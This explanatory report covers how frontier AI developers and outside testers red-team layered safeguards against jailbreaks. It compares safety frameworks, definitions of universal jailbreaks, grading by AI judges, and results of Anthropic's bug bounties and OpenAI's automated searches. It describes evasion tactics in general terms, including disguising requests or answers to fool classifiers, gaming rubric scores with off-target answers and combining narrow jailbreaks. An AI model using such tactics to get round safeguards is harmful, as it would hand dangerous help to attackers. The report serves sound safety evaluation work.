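# How the safeguards of frontier AI models are tested against jailbreaks, and what the results mean for release

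## What are layered safeguards, and what do safety frameworks promise about them?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Many of their skills can be used for both good and harm. For example, a model that can find a software flaw for the engineers who will repair it can also find that flaw for a thief. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are measures meant to keep a model from helping with weapons, cyberattacks and other serious harm while it still helps with everything else. No single measure does this reliably, so developers combine several, an approach usually called defence in depth. The safeguard stack is the full set of layers between a user and harmful help from a model.

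AI developers, government institutes and independent researchers test layered safeguards by red-teaming, which means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. When the concern is misuse, red-teamers look for a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards.

Their findings affect whether a model is released, because the leading developers' safety frameworks tie that decision, at least on paper, to the strength of the model's safeguards. A safety framework sets out which capabilities a developer considers dangerous, how it tests for them, and what protection it intends to have in place once a model acquires them. The three that matter most here are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). These are the companies' own rules, although law has begun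 to overlap with them. OpenAI has a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for models covered by the European Union's AI Act.

### From a capability threshold to a condition of release

Safety frameworks centre on capability thresholds, which describe things a model might be able to do that would make severe harm noticeably more likely. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each area it tracks. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help towards creating a known threat. It reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets.

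Testing then runs in two stages. OpenAI first measures what the model can do with its refusals almost entirely removed, since a determined attacker may remove them too, and it treats any single measurement as a lower bound on what people will later get the model to do. If the model crosses a threshold, staff write a second report on the safeguards, covering the ways the harm could occur, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the remaining risk. A model at High must have adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical must also have them during development.

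In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated its Astra model as the first to reach Critical in cybersecurity. The company's 2025 framework had no safeguard standard for such a model and required a halt to further development until one existed. OpenAI had expected to write the standard before any model reached Critical, but by August 2026 it was rewriting the framework with Astra already close to that level. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, a significant number of Astra workloads stayed on hold in the meantime. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the compute overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%.

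Under an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place. The current policy, which is based on a February 2026 rewrite, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to the recommendations on its own. This turns a condition of release into something closer to a public aim. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier.

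Google DeepMind uses "Critical Capability Levels" and sets alert thresholds below them to give warning before a model reaches them. If a model reaches a misuse level, the company releases it to outside users only after an internal body has found the remaining risk acceptable.

### One harmful request, layer by layer

Suppose someone with an ordinary account asks Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026, to write ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand money for the key.

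Access controls apply before the person types anything. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work, so the person in the example gets Fable 5. Anthropic had already proposed a similar approach in safeguard plans from 2024, in which it would vet partners for their trustworthiness and the benefit of their project to compensate for any safeguards it relaxed.

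The request now goes to a classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. The classifier should block a plain request for ransomware. If the request gets through, it reaches the model, which Anthropic has trained to decline dangerous requests. If the model starts to answer anyway, classifiers also check what it writes. In the 2024 plans, the output classifier updates its score as the text appears, which keeps the delay for ordinary users small. Checking answers as well as requests is useful because a user can disguise a question, but an answer that helps an attacker has to contain the harmful material in some form.

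If all the earlier safeguards fail and the person gets the code, Anthropic can still analyse patterns of use afterwards. This analysis can be slower and more thorough than a real-time check because nobody is waiting for a reply. In the 2024 design, a small model scans the traffic and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. OpenAI's framework describes how suspicious use can lead to an investigation by human staff, an account ban and, in some cases, a report to the police.

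The last layer is repair, in which the developer retrains its classifiers to catch jailbreaks found by monitoring or outside researchers. To help find them, Anthropic runs a bug bounty, a programme that invites outsiders to report weaknesses, usually for payment. Fable 5 needed such a repair within days of its launch because of a reported bypass, which also led to the model's temporary suspension. Anthropic trained a new classifier in roughly two weeks and reports that it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but this figure does not measure how well it would block new techniques.

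Monitoring and repair both come too late to prevent the first harmful answer, so their value depends on how many answers an attacker needs. Monitors have many chances to catch someone who needs weeks of advice on a laboratory project, but only one chance to catch someone who needs a single working piece of code, and that chance comes after the model has supplied the code.

Layering safeguards helps partly because a harmful request has to get past every layer. Suppose an input classifier and an output classifier each miss one harmful request in ten. If their misses were independent, only one harmful request in a hundred would get past both. In practice the misses are likely to be related, because classifiers from the same developer may share blind spots and a skilled attacker looks for phrasing that defeats all of them together. The attacker can also try repeatedly. Multiplying the separate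 failure rates therefore overstates the protection, and attacking all the layers together is a more informative test.

OpenAI has recently applied the same layering to the risk that a model itself does damage. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring while it trains a model, and gives more weight to the model's alignment and system-level controls as access widens. These protections overlap with the ones against misuse, but jailbreak tests like those described above measure only what a hostile user can obtain.

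### Fable 5's four classes and its safety margin

Most questions about security are harder to classify than a request for ransomware, because defenders routinely do the same things as attackers. In a post on Fable 5's cyber classifiers, Anthropic sorts requests into four classes.

"Prohibited use" covers activities that help attackers far more than they help defenders, such as building malware, sabotaging power or water systems, and smuggling out stolen data. The classifiers are meant to block all of it. "High-risk dual use" covers the ordinary work of penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems. These testers gain entry, move from one machine to the next, and write exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). The same act is legitimate or criminal depending on who does it and with whose permission, which a classifier cannot detect. Anthropic blocks this class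 too, until it can better limit access to people it knows to be trustworthy.

"Low-risk dual use" covers activities that favour defence over attack, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. "Benign use" covers everyday tasks such as debugging, installing patches, reading logs and teaching, which the classifiers are not meant to block.

Anthropic counts the search for a vulnerability, meaning a flaw that an attacker could use, as low-risk if other widely available models can find it, and as high-risk if only a model of Fable 5's strength can. The boundary will therefore move as competing models improve.

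A classifier that has to draw such lines will make mistakes, and its developer can choose which kind it makes more often. A safety margin is a band of probably harmless requests that the developer has the classifier block so that fewer harmful ones pass. With a margin, a request has to look clearly safe to get through, not just more likely safe than harmful. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. It covers a large fraction of the low-risk class and some benign requests.

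Anthropic concedes that the larger margin causes many more false positives, harmless requests that the safeguards block, and that users would find this frustrating. The classifier it added in June produced more of them during routine coding and debugging. Neither of the company's two posts on the subject gives a false-positive rate, so a reader cannot work out how many harmless requests are blocked for each harmful one. Requests blocked on Fable 5 go to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, so users still get an answer, though a weaker one.

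The margin also affects what a successful attack means. A user who tricks the classifier into passing a request from inside the margin has technically jailbroken the model, but the response they get is probably harmless. Two developers with equally good classifiers but different margins could therefore report quite different numbers of jailbreaks, and the more cautious developer would look worse.

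### Two yardsticks for a jailbreak

An attacker has to get past the safeguards and also get a useful answer. Testers have two ways to judge whether the answer is useful.

The unsafeguarded baseline is the set of answers the same model gives with its safeguards removed. A jailbroken model may answer vaguely or leave out the step that matters, so comparing its answer with the baseline shows how much of the model's ability the jailbreak recovered. Developers can make this comparison because capability tests already require a version of the model that hardly ever refuses.

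The other is uplift, how much more an attacker can do with the model than with the tools already available. A jailbreak might recover all of the unguarded model's ability at some task and still give no uplift, because a search engine or another developer's model would have worked as well.

Uplift depends on what counts as already available, and developers define that differently. OpenAI defines its biological threshold relative to the tools of 2021, while Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023 in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but its work on jailbreaks uses whatever exists today, including other companies' models. Uplift grows as models improve if the baseline is fixed in the past, but if the baseline moves, a jailbreak that was once alarming can become trivial without any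 change in the model that produced it. A fixed baseline is defensible for measuring how far AI as a whole has raised the danger, and a moving one for measuring what one more leak adds. A claim of "no significant uplift" is therefore hard to interpret without a stated baseline.

### What the three frameworks require

The table gives the operative wording on safeguards against misuse. OpenAI's row uses version 2 of its framework, which the company said in August 2026 it was rewriting.

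| Framework | How robust | Against whom | Who decides | Where jailbreaks come in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking" (recommendation to the industry) | Individuals and small teams for known chemical and biological weapons; well-resourced groups for novel ones | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | In the standard itself |
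| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" | Malicious users, from novices in biology to professional hackers | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | One of three claims that can support a release |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Residual risk at "an acceptable level" | Actors with low to medium resources for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; unspecified for cyber | "the appropriate governance function" | An example of possible evidence |

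Anthropic comes closest to setting a standard specifically for jailbreaks. Because the standard uses the words "reliably" and "sustainably", a trick that works only occasionally, or stops working after a week, would not obviously breach it. For its own models, Anthropic also sets a minimum of classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", its first generation of such filters. This minimum is easier to check than a word like "reliably" because it refers to an actual system. Anthropic expects to keep meeting the wider standard too, but offers no guarantee against attackers who continually adapt.

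OpenAI accepts a wider range of arguments. A developer can argue that users cannot extract the dangerous capability, that monitors will catch them before the harm grows too large, or that the people with access will not misuse it, and OpenAI requires only "one or more" of these claims for each path to harm. A model with mediocre resistance to jailbreaks could therefore qualify, in principle, because of its monitoring. The framework lists ways to test each claim, such as red-teaming scored by success for a given amount of resources and measuring the time it takes to patch a new jailbreak, but only as examples. OpenAI also asks its staff to set an efficacy threshold for every safeguard, but the framework doesn't include any values. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the directions for misuse safeguards fine but objected that it was "very unclear what level of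 assurance would suffice". The objection applies to all three companies, because none of their standards specifies how many hours of attack a safeguard stack should withstand or what success rate attackers should stay below.

Google DeepMind's standard rests almost entirely on judgement. In the company's example, test results might indicate that the refusal rate and jailbreak robustness together make it unlikely that attackers get through. Staff weigh this alongside the scale of the release, the record of past misuse and the safeguards on other companies' models. For a model at a Critical Capability Level, they must also write a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system's risk is below a stated level. Google DeepMind says its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Frontier Risk reviewed the new version in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety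 Framework v3.1* and judged it an improvement on the old one, but one that still relied on internal judgement, with little accountability to anyone outside the company.

All three frameworks take competitors' safeguards into account, so the standard for robust enough safeguards can fall even when a developer's own safeguards haven't changed. Google DeepMind reasons that a release adds less risk if an equally capable public model has weaker protection. OpenAI may lower its requirements after another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, if it says so publicly, overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and it stays more protective than the other developer. Anthropic requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose its directors, when a decision relies heavily on this kind of argument.

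At each company, the people who decide on a release also decide whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's board can overturn its leadership's decisions. Outsiders have less influence over these decisions. OpenAI commits to third-party stress tests of safeguards only where it considers them warranted and good testers are available. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of its risk reports only in certain cases, mainly when important passages have been removed from a report on a very capable model. After the events of June, Anthropic promised the US government early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release.

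Anthropic describes Fable 5's cyber safeguards as the strongest it has ever applied to a model, but its framework sets no threshold for cyberattacks. The framework's table has rows for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have a cyber threshold. Anthropic therefore chose the width of Fable 5's safety margin for this model, and it notes that the classifiers may change in response to feedback and to what it learns from their use.

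## When does a jailbreak count as universal?

The safety frameworks give no figure for how well safeguards must hold, so testers have to choose one. They usually look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to comply with most harmful requests in a whole domain. A narrow jailbreak works for only one behaviour or a few. Many methods fall in between, so testers have to decide how many questions a method must answer, how good the answers must be and how wide a field the questions must cover. Testers have made these choices differently, so two reports of "no universal jailbreaks" can describe quite different results.

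### Where testers set the threshold

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, a 2025 study from Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues defined a universal jailbreak as a prompting method that reliably gets past safeguards on "the vast majority of queries in a specific domain" and elicits highly detailed, specific harmful information. To test for one, they gave outside red-teamers ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats and asked for a single method that answered all ten. An answer counted if it scored at least half the average for answers from a baseline without safeguards. A stricter variant required about as much detail as the baseline. Requiring all ten answers goes beyond the definition, since nine out of ten would already be a vast majority.

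*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's follow-up study, used eight questions. A universal jailbreak again had to answer all of them, with at least 50% of the baseline's score on each. The study also defines a lesser grade, "high-risk vulnerability", for an attack that answers more than five of the eight. The choice of grade changes the count a good deal. Against one older set of classifiers, red-teamers found 13 attacks that reached the lesser grade, and only four of those answered every question.

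In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, an outside research organisation, call a method universal if it works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in any one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They wrote 72 requests for each domain. (Elsewhere they write "greater than 75%", which would raise the threshold from 54 requests to 55.) They set the threshold high partly so that a few doubtful requests could not decide the result, because specialist reviewers had disagreed about some of the chemistry and explosives requests.

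For Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic describes a universal jailbreak as one that "unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviors", without giving a number. In a diagram caption, it instead refers to "an entire class" of harmful behaviors. A jailbreak that unblocked half of a class might fit the first description but not the second.

The summary of the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares models by how much expert effort it takes to jailbreak them for certain categories of malicious request. It doesn't specify what share of questions a jailbreak must get the model to answer, or in how much detail. The institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also reports vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. A vulnerability can fall far short of a universal jailbreak, so this doesn't mean that UK AISI has found one in every system.

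| Tester | Questions | Share a method must answer | Detail required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | 10 on CBRN threats | All | Half the baseline's score; about equal detail in the stricter variant |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 8 on CBRN threats | All (six for a "high-risk vulnerability") | Half the baseline's score |
| Timm and colleagues | 72 in each of five domains | 75% in one domain | Minimum scores from three AI judges |
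| Anthropic, on Fable 5 | Unspecified | "A wide range" | Unspecified |

Suppose a method answers eight of ten questions in adequate detail. It fails Anthropic's 2025 test, which requires all ten, but its 80% success rate exceeds FAR.AI's 75% threshold. It would probably be a high-risk vulnerability but not a universal jailbreak by the 2026 study's standards, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it is universal under the wording for Fable 5. Similar cases came up in the 2025 study, where nine of the 113 reports answered more than six of the ten questions at half the baseline's detail. With a 75% threshold, up to nine reports might have counted as universal.

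Whether a jailbreak counts as universal also depends on how broadly the domain is defined. Anthropic's two studies treat CBRN threats as one domain, while FAR.AI splits them up and requires success in only one part. A method that works well only for chemistry could therefore be universal by FAR.AI's rule but fall far short of Anthropic's.

A rule that requires an answer to every question also gets harder to satisfy as the list grows. If a method works on 95% of all possible questions in a domain, and its failures are independent, it has about a 60% chance of answering all of ten questions but only about a 2% chance of answering all of 72. A single hard question can decide the outcome. In the 2025 study, only four reports had an adequate answer to the most resistant question, while more than 30 had one for the easiest. A short list, however, measures a method's success rate imprecisely. Timm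 and colleagues calculate that an attacker would need 103 trials to confirm, with conventional statistical confidence, that a method with a true success rate of 85% passes the 75% threshold.

### How testers grade an answer

FAR.AI's first round of screening involves 240,000 answers (1,500 methods, each tried on 40 requests and four models), too many for specialists to read. AI models therefore do most of the grading, usually with a rubric, which is a checklist of what a full answer contains.

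Sharma and colleagues built their rubrics from the answers of a model without safeguards. For each question, they sampled five answers, had a language model list the key points in each, and merged the lists, keeping the points that most of the answers shared. Another model then converted any disguised text in each submitted answer into plain English and counted how many of the key points the answer covered. One rubric had 12 key points, and unsafeguarded answers covered 9.2 of them on average. The pass mark was half of that, rounded up to 5, so an answer could pass while leaving out seven key points.

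This kind of scoring measures overlap with the baseline and doesn't check whether the instructions would work. If the unsafeguarded model gets a step wrong, an answer that repeats the mistake can still earn the point. Some red-teamers exploited this scoring by asking about harmless processes that share technical vocabulary with dangerous ones, or by drawing out very long answers that touched on many topics. One such answer never mentioned the toxin but scored 8 out of 12, while a real answer from the unsafeguarded model scored 10. When the researchers read high-scoring reports by hand, they found many answers that lacked the context an attacker would need. In their separate automated tests, another model had to confirm that an answer addressed the original question, but the bug bounty did not include this step.

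Timm and colleagues use three AI judges to score, from 0 to 1, how fully an answer complies, how relevant it is to the request, and how much of the rubric's harmful content it contains. An answer counts as a success only if it scores at least 0.75 on compliance, 0.75 on relevance and 0.5 on the rubric. The relevance score should catch off-target answers like the one about the toxin. But all three judges run on the same small model, GPT-5.4-mini, so they may make the same mistakes.

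FAR.AI's rubrics come from a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, not from the model being tested. FAR.AI's scores therefore measure how much harmful content an answer contains, but not how much of the tested model's own ability the jailbreak recovered. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they do not directly assess accuracy or uplift.

### What grading errors do to the result

To check the AI judges, five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand. They were not subject specialists, so they assessed whether a technical answer was specific enough for a specialist to evaluate, not whether it was correct. A second person labelled a fifth of the sample, and agreement was good (0.80 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and reaches 1 when two people always agree). The AI judges matched the human labels on 89.0% of answers. They wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed jailbreaks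 as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

Those figures make the judges look somewhat more accurate than they are. The team reviewed again, blind, only the 84 answers on which judges and people had disagreed, so the review could only raise the rate of agreement. Before this review, the judges had missed 28.5% of the successful jailbreaks. The figure for missed jailbreaks also comes entirely from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because after the review none of the 200 sampled answers from two better-protected models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, counted as a successful jailbreak.

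Errors of this size can change which methods count as universal. If the judges miss 23.6% of successes and wrongly pass 2.3% of failures, the method in the earlier example, which really succeeds on 80% of requests, has a measured success rate of about 62% and fails FAR.AI's test after all. A method would have to succeed on about 98% of requests to reach a measured 75%. In biology, where the judges missed a third of the successes and passed none of the failures, even a perfect method would average 67%.

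The real distortion is probably smaller, because judges are likely to miss fewer answers when a method gets a model to comply fully and plainly. Ten methods did meet the threshold in biology on Grok 4.3. Still, FAR.AI's counts of universal jailbreaks are best read as minimums, and Timm and colleagues say there may be more than their evaluation indicates. The comparison between models seems more reliable, because the order of the models stayed the same when they recalculated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak with thresholds between 60% and 90%.

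Grading in Anthropic's 2025 bug bounty erred mainly in the attackers' favour, by passing off-target answers. Nobody got passing answers to all ten questions even so, which makes the negative result more convincing. If a grader misses real successes, a finding of no universal jailbreaks deserves less confidence.

### Breadth against depth

Testers care how many questions a jailbreak works on because the attackers they worry about need help with many. Sharma and colleagues were concerned with non-experts who want to carry out a long scientific process. These attackers need help at nearly every stage and can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so a jailbreak is of little use to them unless it reliably produces detailed answers to most questions.

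The same study illustrates the effect with a simple model of a process in which every step must succeed. An attacker completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. Sharma and colleagues assume, based on their most successful red-teamer, that an attacker facing the safeguards gets a fully detailed answer to 60% of questions and a half-detailed answer to the rest. The chance of completing a step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 77%.

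The drop from 95% to 77% is modest for a single step, but over ten steps the chance of finishing falls from 60% to 7%. Over fifty steps, Sharma and colleagues report a median reduction of about 100,000-fold. They offer the calculation as an illustration rather than an estimate. Real steps vary in difficulty and depend on one another, and a novice can often recover from a mistake by asking again, which would make the benefit of the safeguards smaller than calculated.

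The same arithmetic supports an objection to focusing on universal jailbreaks. Someone who can already do 49 of the 50 steps needs help with only one, so the safeguards no longer protect against that person once a narrow jailbreak gives a full answer on that step. A skilled attacker can also check the answer and fix its errors. In cybersecurity, the whole task may be to produce a single piece of working code, so one narrow jailbreak could be enough.

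Anthropic considers narrow harmful jailbreaks typically low to moderate in severity because "the narrowness limits the attacker", and breadth is one of four criteria in its proposed severity scale. This reasoning is persuasive if a narrow jailbreak unlocks an arbitrary part of a domain, since that part probably won't be the one a given attacker needs. But skilled attackers know what they lack and can search for a jailbreak that unlocks only that, which should be easier than finding a universal one. How much this matters depends on how many would-be attackers lack only one answer, which a universality test can't measure.

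Attackers can also combine several narrow methods. Sharma and colleagues accounted for this by pooling each person's reports. At the stricter standard, the best participant got answers to six of the ten questions across all their attempts, compared with five for the best single report. Combining methods added little in that study, but the pooling did not cover attackers who share methods.

A jailbreak that works on many requests can also produce poor answers, because disguising a request often makes the model worse at answering it. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two such attacks on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. A jailbreak that weakens the model this much might get it to answer questions across a whole domain and still give a novice unreliable instructions. Timm and colleagues warn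 against relying on this loss of ability, citing newer research in which it disappears as models become more capable.

Neither a proportion nor an all-or-nothing rule accounts for which questions a method fails on. If the method that gets answers to eight questions out of ten fails on two steps that any textbook explains, the attacker has lost almost nothing, but the safeguards may have worked if those two are the steps that defeat most novices. Sharma and colleagues therefore recommend choosing questions that malicious actors would need answered.

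## What have developers' own red-teaming programmes found?

Anthropic has published unusually detailed accounts of attacks on its own safeguards. It pays outsiders to try to break its classifiers, then reports how many succeeded. OpenAI's recent system cards, the documents a developer publishes about a new model's tests, describe a programme that relies more on automated attacks and specialist firms.

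### The prototype of January 2025

The bug bounty that Sharma and colleagues described in January 2025 ran for two months on the bug-bounty platform HackerOne. About 800 people applied. Anthropic invited 405 of them based on their free time, red-teaming experience and "demonstrated ethical judgment", and the group ranged from university professors to newcomers. Anthropic estimates that 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

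Participants in Anthropic's programme attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was guarded by an input classifier and an output classifier. Anthropic explained the architecture to them and asked for a single method that would get the model to answer all ten CBRN questions. It offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the method worked on, and spent $95,000 in all. For most of the programme, participants could resubmit a report once after learning which of their answers had passed.

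None of the 113 reports unlocked all ten questions. One seemed to, but the researchers found that an error in the surrounding software had let through up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) after the output classifier flagged the answer. They attributed this to the deployment rather than the classifiers and left the report out of the result. That is fair if the aim is to judge the classifiers, but the error was still a flaw in the safeguards as a whole, and an attacker could exploit it whichever component was at fault.

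The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. Nearly all of that traffic is presumably harmless, so almost every refusal would have been a false positive. Sharma and colleagues call the rate impractically high and say they prioritised robustness. Their red-teaming result is evidence of what a very strict filter can withstand, but that filter was too strict to release in a product.

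To see which layer was doing the work, the researchers took a random tenth of the prompts from the bounty and ran them against weaker versions of the system:

| Configuration | Share of prompts that produced a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| Model with no safety training | about 16% |
| Model trained to refuse | about 14% |
| The same, plus an input classifier | 2% |
| The same, plus input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

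The first figure is low because participants reworded the questions so heavily that even a model with no safeguards often gave an answer that didn't count. The classifiers provided almost all the protection. The model's refusal training, the only protection most chatbots had at the time, stopped few of these prompts.

Sharma and colleagues also point out that participants earned their money once an answer reached half the detail of the unsafeguarded baseline. Participants therefore had little reason to push further, and better incentives might have produced stronger attacks.

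### The public demonstration of February 2025

Anthropic then tried to reduce the refusals. It gave the classifiers many more examples of harmless content, reset their thresholds and built them on a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. A version that covered only chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. A version for the wider CBRN field refused about 1.74% of traffic. In an automated test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, the chemical-weapons classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

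From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers of this kind. Sharma and colleagues set eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. Of the 13,960 people who tried, 339 passed at least one level, and Anthropic counts only those 339 as participants.

Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did so on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak. It called another borderline, because the participant had to feed in parts of the answer to pass the last question and change the method substantially to pass some others. The other two got detailed answers to every question, but Anthropic ruled that their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal. On the third day, Anthropic had offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and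 $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

The classifiers may have failed partly because Anthropic had made them less strict, but other conditions had also changed. The questions covered a narrower field, anyone could take part rather than only an invited group, and an automated grader told participants whether an answer had passed, whereas the bounty had given them a single round of feedback. Anthropic notes that a real attacker could check an answer only by trying to follow its instructions, which is far slower. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week, although on a live product it could have investigated suspicious accounts and patched the weaknesses attackers found.

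The two programmes also produced too few universal jailbreaks to establish that the later system was weaker. Anthropic estimates that the 339 participants worked for about 3,700 hours and found one, while participants in the earlier bounty worked for 4,720 hours and found none. If the two systems had been equally easy to break per hour, the bounty would still have had about a 28% chance of finding none. The results do give a reason not to assume that a usable system will resist jailbreaks just because an unusable one did.

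### The successor of January 2026

By the time of the second study, red-teamers had found ways to disguise an answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. It worked better than the older pair of classifiers but took 50% more computing power to run, and most of the rest of the study is about reducing that amount.

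The first attempt was a cascade. A small classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one, which determined what to block. The small classifier could flag traffic liberally, since a false alarm led only to a second check. But because it ran on every conversation, it accounted for about 77% of the system's cost.

The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple calculation on the numbers a model already produces internally as it generates text. The probe needs almost no extra computation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. For those conversations, the system combines the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's. The researchers found that, on jailbreak attempts, the scores of a probe and a classifier agreed less than those of two classifiers, so a probe and a classifier are less likely to miss the same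 attacks.

Bounty participants attacked all four systems, but some more than others. The study therefore compares the systems by the number of "high-risk vulnerabilities" per thousand queries. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that unlocks answers to at least six of eight questions.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand queries | Cost relative to older classifiers | Live traffic refused |
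|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The reported compute savings are plausible. The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier, and the cascade's own figures explain most of the later saving. Removing the stage that ran on all traffic and roughly halving the traffic that reaches the compute-heavy stage reduces compute from 27.8% to about 3.5%.

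Cunningham and colleagues' final system refused 0.05% of queries, a modest improvement on the 0.073% refused by their own implementation of the older classifiers. They compare their result with the 0.38% reported in the 2025 study, which makes the improvement look more than sevenfold. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two before it. Still, one refusal in 2,000 queries is far below 44%. The figure comes from a month in which the classifiers scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it covers only CBRN topics. It should not be applied to Fable 5's cyber classifiers, which have a much larger safety margin.

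The robustness ranking is the weakest part of the table because it rests on a single finding in 198,000 queries. If the final system were as vulnerable as the older classifiers, red-teamers would on average have found about four high-risk vulnerabilities in that many queries, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. One finding is also about the expected result if the final system were no more robust than the exchange classifier or the cascade.

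For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and cut the reward for attacks that answered only some of them, which could have led people to develop and submit fewer partial successes. The model the classifiers protected changed too, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues don't think the switch to Opus 4 affected their comparison much, because the 2025 study found that the classifiers mattered far more than the model.

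Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for either the cascade or the final system. However, a footnote reports that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find one for the cascade, using substantial effort and automated tools. This is the only case here in which a bounty's negative result was checked by a stronger test. The study doesn't report a comparable outside success against the final system, or whether the same experts tried to break it.

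### What the bounties pay for

Anthropic raised its top reward from $15,000 in the first bounty to between $25,000 and $35,000 in the later ones, but a top reward goes only to someone who succeeds. Averaged over the estimated hours participants worked, the first programme paid about $20 an hour. An expert who doubted that a universal jailbreak existed, or that they would be the one to find it, might reasonably have spent the time on something else.

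The revised terms, which applied to the cascade and the final system, paid more for a universal jailbreak and less for a partial one. Anthropic also multiplied the payment by 1.05 for each answer that reached 75% of the baseline's detail. This partly fixes a problem with the first bounty, in which participants had no reason to improve an answer once it passed. But the lower payment for partial jailbreaks makes the programme less informative about narrow ones. Someone who finds a reliable way to get the model to answer one dangerous question now has less reason to report it, so a shortage of reports is weak evidence that few such jailbreaks exist.

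Participants had to describe how they developed each attack and estimate how long it took, and they agreed to terms on how Anthropic would store and use their data. In return, they got practice questions with the grading rubrics, which Anthropic says improved the quality of submissions. They also got access to a special version of the model that used no credits. Anthropic introduced this version partly because some people had been misusing the free access. Its query counts exclude users whose requests the classifiers refused 5% of the time or less, because they may not have been red-teaming.

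That filter removes people who were using the model for ordinary work. It could also remove a very skilled attacker whose requests rarely trigger the classifiers, although such a person would presumably soon appear in the results.

### OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) covers a family of three models that the company treats as High capability in both biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours, or about 80 years of work for a single Nvidia A100 chip, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. The company expects any model to have some universal jailbreaks, so it says it aims to make them slow and costly to find.

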